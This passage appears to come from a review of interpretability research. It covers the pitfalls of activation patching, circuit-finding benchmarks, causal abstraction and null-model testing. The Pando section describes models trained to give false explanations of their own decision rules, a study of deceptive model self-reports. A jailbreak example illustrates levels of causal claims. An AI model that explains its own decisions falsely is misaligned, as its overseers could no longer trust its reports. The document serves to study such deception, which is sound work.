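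The probes predicted the other models' correctness with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the probe's directions, only 1.5% of answers changed on the five problems that all 14 models in the main comparison had solved. That is about one of 70 answers. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, an average of 5.5% of answers changed, ranging from 3% to 7% across eight models.

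They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. The small effect is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence. The probe is only about three percentage points better than a constant guess, so we should expect little change from removing the information it detects. The 5.5% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many answers would change after removing random directions. A signal that predicts correctness may simply reflect how difficult a problem is, which a model could represent without needing it to choose an answer.

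In one model, zeroing a single attention head changed up to 63% of answers on a set of 30 problems. Usama and Chang acknowledge that this result doesn't locate the correctness signal either, because zeroing a head removes everything it contributes.

### Changing a direction that the network does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an error in the opposite direction. A patch can have exactly the effect that a hypothesis predicts even though the patched direction normally carries nothing to the output. Their example is a network that stores an input x as three numbers and then adds two of them with different weights:

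hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 2·(second value) + (third value) = x

Only the third value carries x to the output. The first, like h4, varies but has no effect, and the second, like h5, could have an effect but never varies.

Now suppose x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, and a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the first two values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value gives the same output. The first value differs between the runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second value, which changes the output.

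The toy network has the same weakness once it includes h5. Patching the sum of h4 and h5 from a run with h1 = 0 changes them from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and −0.5, which lowers y from 6 to 1. Patching h1 has the same effect. Both explanations would pass a test that compares only outputs.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in layer 8's feed-forward block that encodes which name comes first. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task. The block's 3,072 hidden values pass through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on what the block writes to the residual stream.

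The metric is how much a patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and more than 100% reverses it.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next matrix uses | 13.5% | 0.2% |
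| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction in the row space the test keeps | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction works by activating a normally dormant pathway. They accept the residual-stream direction as a genuine representation because most of its effect remained in the same test and other evidence about the circuit supported it.

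Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard these effects as real facts about the geometry of activations. Activations often vary in directions that the next layer ignores, and a faithful representation can include some of that variation. They also think a method that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, since a similar method had reached about 85% on a different task in another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component needn't change the answer alone, because three components with effects of this size would be enough to change it together.

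The reply's main technical argument is that the test for illusions would reject even the third value in the three-number network. The part of that value's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this part gives an output of 1.8, while patching the full third value gives 5.

The calculation leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length, but the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1. Rescaling the vector gives an output of 5, so the third value then passes the test. A footnote in the reply says rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but it makes the illusion disappear. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because its useful part points the same way, along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, both directions fail. The test therefore can't distinguish them in this network either way, though it may do better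 in GPT-2, where the next layer uses many more dimensions.

Patching the whole block is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on dividing up a direction. It shows that the block's normal variation doesn't reduce the preference, whatever one direction can do alone. The remaining dispute is about which units count as natural. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the three-number network would swap the roles of the misleading and faithful directions, but they argue that a comparable rotation of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from separate components, which they find implausible.

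### Which tools find circuits and variables?

*MIB* compares a wider range of methods on four tasks and four ordinary language models, plus a small model with a known circuit. To score a method that finds circuits, it builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from another prompt. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains:

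faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

Each distance in the table is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. The score for the known circuit is the chance that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit |
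|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patch of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Trained mask over all connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

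Apart from the random ranking, information flow routes is the only method here that neither changes activations nor estimates the effect of changing them. It identifies connections where the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. It usually beat random circuits, though it was worse than random on IOI in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it was far behind the gradient methods.

Attribution patching approximates exact patching, so we would expect exact patching to do at least as well. It did in GPT-2, but more surprisingly, it did worse in Qwen and ranked the known circuit's connections worse than chance. *MIB* suggests two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that the experiments used fewer examples for it, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. Even when the mathematics relating the two methods is correct, it therefore doesn't reliably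 predict which will find the better circuit.

The other part of *MIB* looks for the variables of a proposed algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. Researchers exchange a set of features between runs and measure interchange intervention accuracy. On easy science questions in Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy across layers for the position variable was:

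- 76% for DAS;
- 64% for selected principal components;
- 63% for selected neurons;
- 54% for selected SAE features;
- 43% for the whole activation.

DAS usually scored highest on the other tasks too, and SAE features were generally no better than neurons. DAS's lead was predictable because it learns its directions by maximising agreement with the algorithm, which the test measures. *MIB* describes DAS as a standard for judging methods that learn features without this supervision. Causal abstraction provided the test but didn't predict whether SAE features or neurons would come closer to that standard.

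Researchers later submitted improved methods to a competition based on *MIB*. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped them find circuits, and that non-linear changes of coordinates substantially improved the search for variables.

### Predicting what a model will do

These benchmarks score a method by intervening on the model, which favours methods designed around interventions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether a tool's output helps someone predict a model's decisions. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation that cited irrelevant facts, and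 some were not trained to explain their rule.

GPT-5.1 then received ten of a model's decisions and one tool's output, and wrote a likely rule. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over all rules.

| Extra information | No training in explanation | False explanations | True explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
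| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 |

RelP and plain gradients were the only internal tools that consistently helped, and asking the model worked better when its answers were true. The gains were small. A program that assumed the rule was a decision tree, with no access to the model's internals, did about as well as the plain gradient. It scored 77.1% when the model had no training in explanation and 78.5% when the model gave false explanations. RelP had a larger advantage in identifying which facts mattered, scoring 78.4 against 61.6 for the ten decisions alone. Knowing which facts matter doesn't reveal the exact thresholds in a rule, which limits how much it can improve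 predictions.

To explain the ranking, Zhong and colleagues examined what made each tool's scores vary in the car models. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained an additional 55.5% of the variation in RelP scores and 19.0% for gradients, but only 2.3% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it. The same problem arose with h4. The model represents all ten facts because they are in the prompt, so a tool that reads them does not necessarily reveal which ones affect the decision.

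The distinction between reading and changing activations gives a reason to expect gradients to beat the logit lens, but it does not explain the rest of the ranking. The SAE tool also used gradients to choose its features, and circuit tracing also estimates contributions to the output, yet neither reliably helped. In the analysis of the car models, membership of the hidden rule explained just 0.1% of the variation in the SAE tool's scores, so much of the useful signal was lost somewhere between the gradient and the described features. Knowing which operations two tools share was not enough to predict whether their results would agree, as with the conflicting input attributions that data scientists see.

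## Can a unifying framework fit any network to any explanation?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) did well on *MIB* because it can rotate a network's activations until patching them gives the outputs that a proposed algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction also allows alignment maps that transform activations in any other way, linear or not, that loses no information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all such maps are allowed, then under a few assumptions every network matches every algorithm for the task it performs. Even a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs that give the predicted output, would then be no evidence for the proposed algorithm.

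### A map that supplies the answers

The proof constructs an alignment map that works like an enormous lookup table. As a small example, which isn't from the paper, suppose a network adds three digits and has already computed the total by the site under study. The site holds two numbers, the first a code that lists the digits and the second their total, so for the input (1, 2, 3) it holds (123, 6). The network outputs the total and never uses the code.

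A researcher claims that the site stores a partial sum, as in the earlier algorithm with s = x + y and output = s + z. The claim is false, but the researcher can make it pass by choosing suitable coordinates:

1. For every ordinary run, write the code twice. The activation (123, 6) becomes (123, 123), and the activation for (4, 6, 9), which is (469, 19), becomes (469, 469).
2. Assign the first coordinate to s. The value 469 stands for the digits 4, 6 and 9, so it means s = 10.
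3. Patch s from (4, 6, 9) into (1, 2, 3) by copying the first coordinate. This gives (469, 123), a pair that no ordinary run produces, so the researcher is free to decide which activation it stands for.
4. The algorithm predicts 10 + 3 = 13. Let the pair stand for an unused activation whose total is 13, such as (1123469, 13).

The network then outputs 13, as predicted. Doing the same for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs gives an IIA of 100%. If the researcher had claimed instead that s = x + z, the prediction would be 13 + 2 = 15, and the table would contain (1123469, 15). The network's only contribution to the agreement is its ability to output whatever total it receives. A rotation of two numbers has only one adjustable angle, so it couldn't store such a table.

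Sutter and colleagues carry out this kind of construction layer by layer, for algorithms with many variables. They assume that:

- one could list all the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
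- the network solves the task.

In the adding network, the code keeps the inputs distinct, the total can take any value, and the second coordinate is the spare one, which still records the base input after a patch.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct if it computes with unlimited precision. They also found no two identical activations among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. The assumption about possible answers can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though this seems to be rare. The last assumption limits "every algorithm" to those that give the right answers on ordinary runs. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and a map learned from examples might not work on new ones.

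### Fitting networks that cannot do the task

To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with reversible neural networks, which can bend activation space and run backwards to undo the change. They trained each map on one set of patches and measured IIA on another.

In one experiment, a small network did the earlier task of comparing two pairs, with vectors in place of shapes, and was more than 99% accurate. For algorithms that begin by checking one or both pairs, rotations gave much lower IIA at the third layer than at earlier layers, while the non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every layer. A researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the network's later layers no longer keep these variables in an accessible form. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% IIA on an untrained copy of the network.

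However, for an algorithm that only stores the first vector, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training patches almost perfectly but never exceeded 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. The activations still distinguished the inputs, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the map's limited capacity. Tests with maps of ordinary size can therefore still rule out some algorithms, despite the theorem's guarantee for maps of unlimited size.

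The other main experiment used the IOI task in four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is named first or second. The algorithm then picks the other name, so guessing would be right half the time. Only the two larger models learn this task. Yet the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained versions of all four. It also fitted the trained versions of the two smaller models, though less accurately. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to 100% only once training had finished, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

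Untrained networks violate the theorem's last assumption, but the lookup table suggests why they are still easy to fit. IIA measures accuracy on patched runs, where the map can supply an activation that produces the right answer even if the network can't find that answer by itself.

### Three ways to limit the map

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, which assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger et al., 2025) noted that there was no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. But some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols developed clearly non-linear "onion" representations, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues also point out that a test that assumes linear representations can't establish that representations are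 linear.

Two of their additional experiments help to show what each kind of limit achieves. One used networks that had to evaluate a logical expression with three conditions, a, b and c. Two algorithms always give the same answer:

(a and b) or (b and c)

b and (a or c)

Sutter and colleagues trained a network so that its second layer encoded the intermediate values of the first algorithm, then tested both. In the other experiment, they trained the map for Pythia-410M on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set.

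| Network and test | IIA with rotations | IIA with non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Logic network, the algorithm it was trained on | about 100% | about 100% |
| Logic network, the rival algorithm | about 75% | almost the same as above |
| Trained Pythia-410M, new names | fairly high | 100% |
| Untrained Pythia-410M, new names | low | low |

Rotations favoured the right algorithm in the logic network, but the training method had placed the variables in particular neurons, where a linear map such as a rotation can easily find them.

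Linear maps can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (2026) considers a model with an inert neuron, which has no causal role, and a direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. A linear map can select a direction at 45 degrees to both. Suppose the inert neuron records the subject's gender and differs by 2 between two sentences, while the value for singular or plural is the same in both. Patching along the 45-degree direction raises both values by 1, so a difference in gender now affects the verb. The misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-number network worked similarly, but acted through a normally dormant value.

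A penalty on complexity would permit non-linear maps but favour simple ones. This assumes that networks store information in forms that are simple for the chosen type of map, and researchers would still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who trained probes faced the same question. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise and how briefly it could be described, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled it. Complexity is still worth measuring. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map worked at every stage of training, while a one-layer map worked only later. The eight-layer map's IIA alone would suggest that training had changed nothing.

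Testing on unseen inputs works only if the new inputs break whatever shortcut the map has learned. New names broke it for the untrained Pythia model. But Sutter and colleagues also tested the logic networks on new inputs, drawn at random from the same range as the training inputs, and the non-linear map still fitted the wrong algorithm. A convincing test has to change something that a memorised table would depend on.

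### One small network, several perfect explanations

More than one explanation may pass even a strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for rival explanations, which is possible only in very small networks. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

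They counted explanations from two starting points. Starting from the network, they listed its circuits and kept those that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each of these circuits, they counted every way to read the neurons as logic gates that passed the same step-by-step consistency test as locally consistent abstractions. Starting from each of two candidate algorithms, they went through all the subsets of neurons that might hold its intermediate variables and counted those with an IIA of 100%.

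Every stage of both searches had several perfect answers. Many circuits computed XOR, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations. Both algorithms matched the network in more than one place. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but propose different algorithms or locations, so these explanations were not just accounts of the network at different levels of detail.

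A neuron could have two readings. If it holds x + y, where x and y are each 0 or 1, its value is 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold between 0 and 1 it computes "x or y", and with a threshold between 1 and 2 it computes "x and y".

XOR is a lenient test because it has only four inputs, which gives 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Larger tasks offer many more ways to tell explanations apart, but they also have far more candidate explanations, too many to list. The search therefore proves that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique answer, but it doesn't show how many equally good alternatives a typical finding about a language model has.

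More interventions can sometimes eliminate rival explanations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues work through a network in which sites A and B both copy a bit X, and the output is 1 if either site is 1. Setting just one site to 0 preserves the output on every input, so a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two are the same size. But if X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the B-only circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both sites. Adding interventions can't increase the number of explanations that pass perfectly. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

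An explanation can also agree with a network under interventions without specifying where in the network a variable is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points this out for exact transformations. Constructive abstraction does give each variable a location, but after a change of coordinates, that location is in the new coordinates the researcher chose.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

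A shared notation can make different kinds of evidence look interchangeable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate them with a "ladder" of causal claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** A probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable at that layer, not that the layer computes it.
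- **Intervention:** Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about the tested prompts, but not that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).
- **Counterfactual:** A jailbreak succeeded, but a particular change to the activations would have made the model refuse that same prompt.

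Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues argue that published work often ignores this. An SAE's sparse reconstruction is associational evidence, yet researchers may want to conclude that the SAE's features are the model's unique set of concepts. Ablating a circuit is an intervention, but a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the circuit is the only one responsible.

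The list of basic operations separates the first two levels, because only the second requires a write operation. The list doesn't show whether the evidence supports only one explanation, which Joshi and colleagues treat as a separate requirement.

The counterfactual level is easier to reach for neural networks than for people. A researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without a drug. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To find out what a model would have done if it had represented a request as less harmful, a researcher has to know which activation change corresponds to that difference.

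*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checks whether authors state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. Activation patching, for example, may depend on the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. DAS depends on the assumption that its search has found a real alignment rather than an artefact.

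None of the ten audited papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction, patching and probing had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five used a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions that would justify it, and three did so partly. The two that kept the score separate from the assumptions were both critiques of existing methods.

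Two coders then classified 30 papers and judged that 19 or 26 of them substituted validation for assumptions, depending on how the audit resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, but this means little, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which wouldn't show whether a paper had such a section. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it included the main text, but it had one coder and a hand-picked sample. It shows that some influential papers leave their assumptions unstated, but it doesn't show how common this is.

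Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. They want authors to then list the assumptions, test at least one or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

The dead salmon in Méloux and colleagues' title comes from a 2009 study. Researchers put the fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, which can be uncertain or wrong. A researcher would specify a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation allowed,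 and a measure of error, D. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer, answer predicted by e)

IIA fits this definition because it equals 1 − L(e) when the questions are randomly chosen patches and each wrong prediction counts as 1. Like any average from a sample, IIA should come with a measure of uncertainty.

They also propose null models, which are networks that lack the mechanism under study. The researcher repeats the entire analysis on many randomised networks and calculates

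p = (1 + randomised networks that score at least as high) / (1 + all randomised networks)

If none of 100 randomised networks matches the real one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues applied this to probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomly initialised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the randomised networks. The other layers may still contain this information, since the numbers that encode each word already contain much of it, and some survives a pass through random layers.

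The choice of null model therefore determines what the comparison measures. In a test on Pythia-160M, Méloux and colleagues used probes to predict the locations of named places. For the null model, they randomised the layers but kept the trained word encodings, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing the encodings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. Comparing the probes with guessing would have made the layers appear to contain knowledge that was mostly in the word encodings.

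The proposals catch different mistakes. The perfect IIA of the untrained Pythia models comes from interventions, so under the ladder of claims it would be a problem only if someone used it to claim more than an effect of patching. With a list of assumptions, readers would know that the alignment map must not be solving the task itself, but someone would still have to test this. Comparison with a null model would reveal the problem immediately, because if every random network also scores 100%, the p-value is 1.

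A null model wouldn't show which algorithm the logic network uses. With non-linear maps, untrained networks often scored above 80%, while the trained network scored close to 100% for both algorithms. Both algorithms could therefore score higher on the trained network than on untrained ones, although the researchers had trained it to use only one. Detecting this problem requires testing the rival algorithm too, with a map that can't fit both.

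### Faults of the language or of its use?

A curve with 100 adjustable coefficients can pass through any 100 points with different horizontal positions. This is a reason to use fewer coefficients, not a flaw in algebra. Causal abstraction can be defended similarly. Its definitions make the alignment map explicit, so anyone can ask how flexible the map was, how the researcher chose it, and whether a random network would have scored as well. Sutter and colleagues could prove their theorem only because the definitions state exactly which maps are allowed. Unstated assumptions and missing null models are failures of reporting, and they also affect probes and SAEs, which many researchers use without any formal theory.

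This defence succeeds if causal abstraction is a language for stating hypotheses, but it is weaker if causal abstraction is meant to define what it is for a network to implement an algorithm. If any suitable map is enough, the adding network implements both s = x + y and s = x + z, although it uses neither partial sum after the site in question. A definition that avoids this result has to exclude some maps and justify excluding them. Geiger and colleagues accept that the dispute over linear maps is connected to the question of which operations on a network should count as evidence, and they look for an answer in the role that representations play in explanations. Rotations are currently a reasonable choice for language models because of what researchers have found inside those models, but the definition of abstraction doesn't require them.
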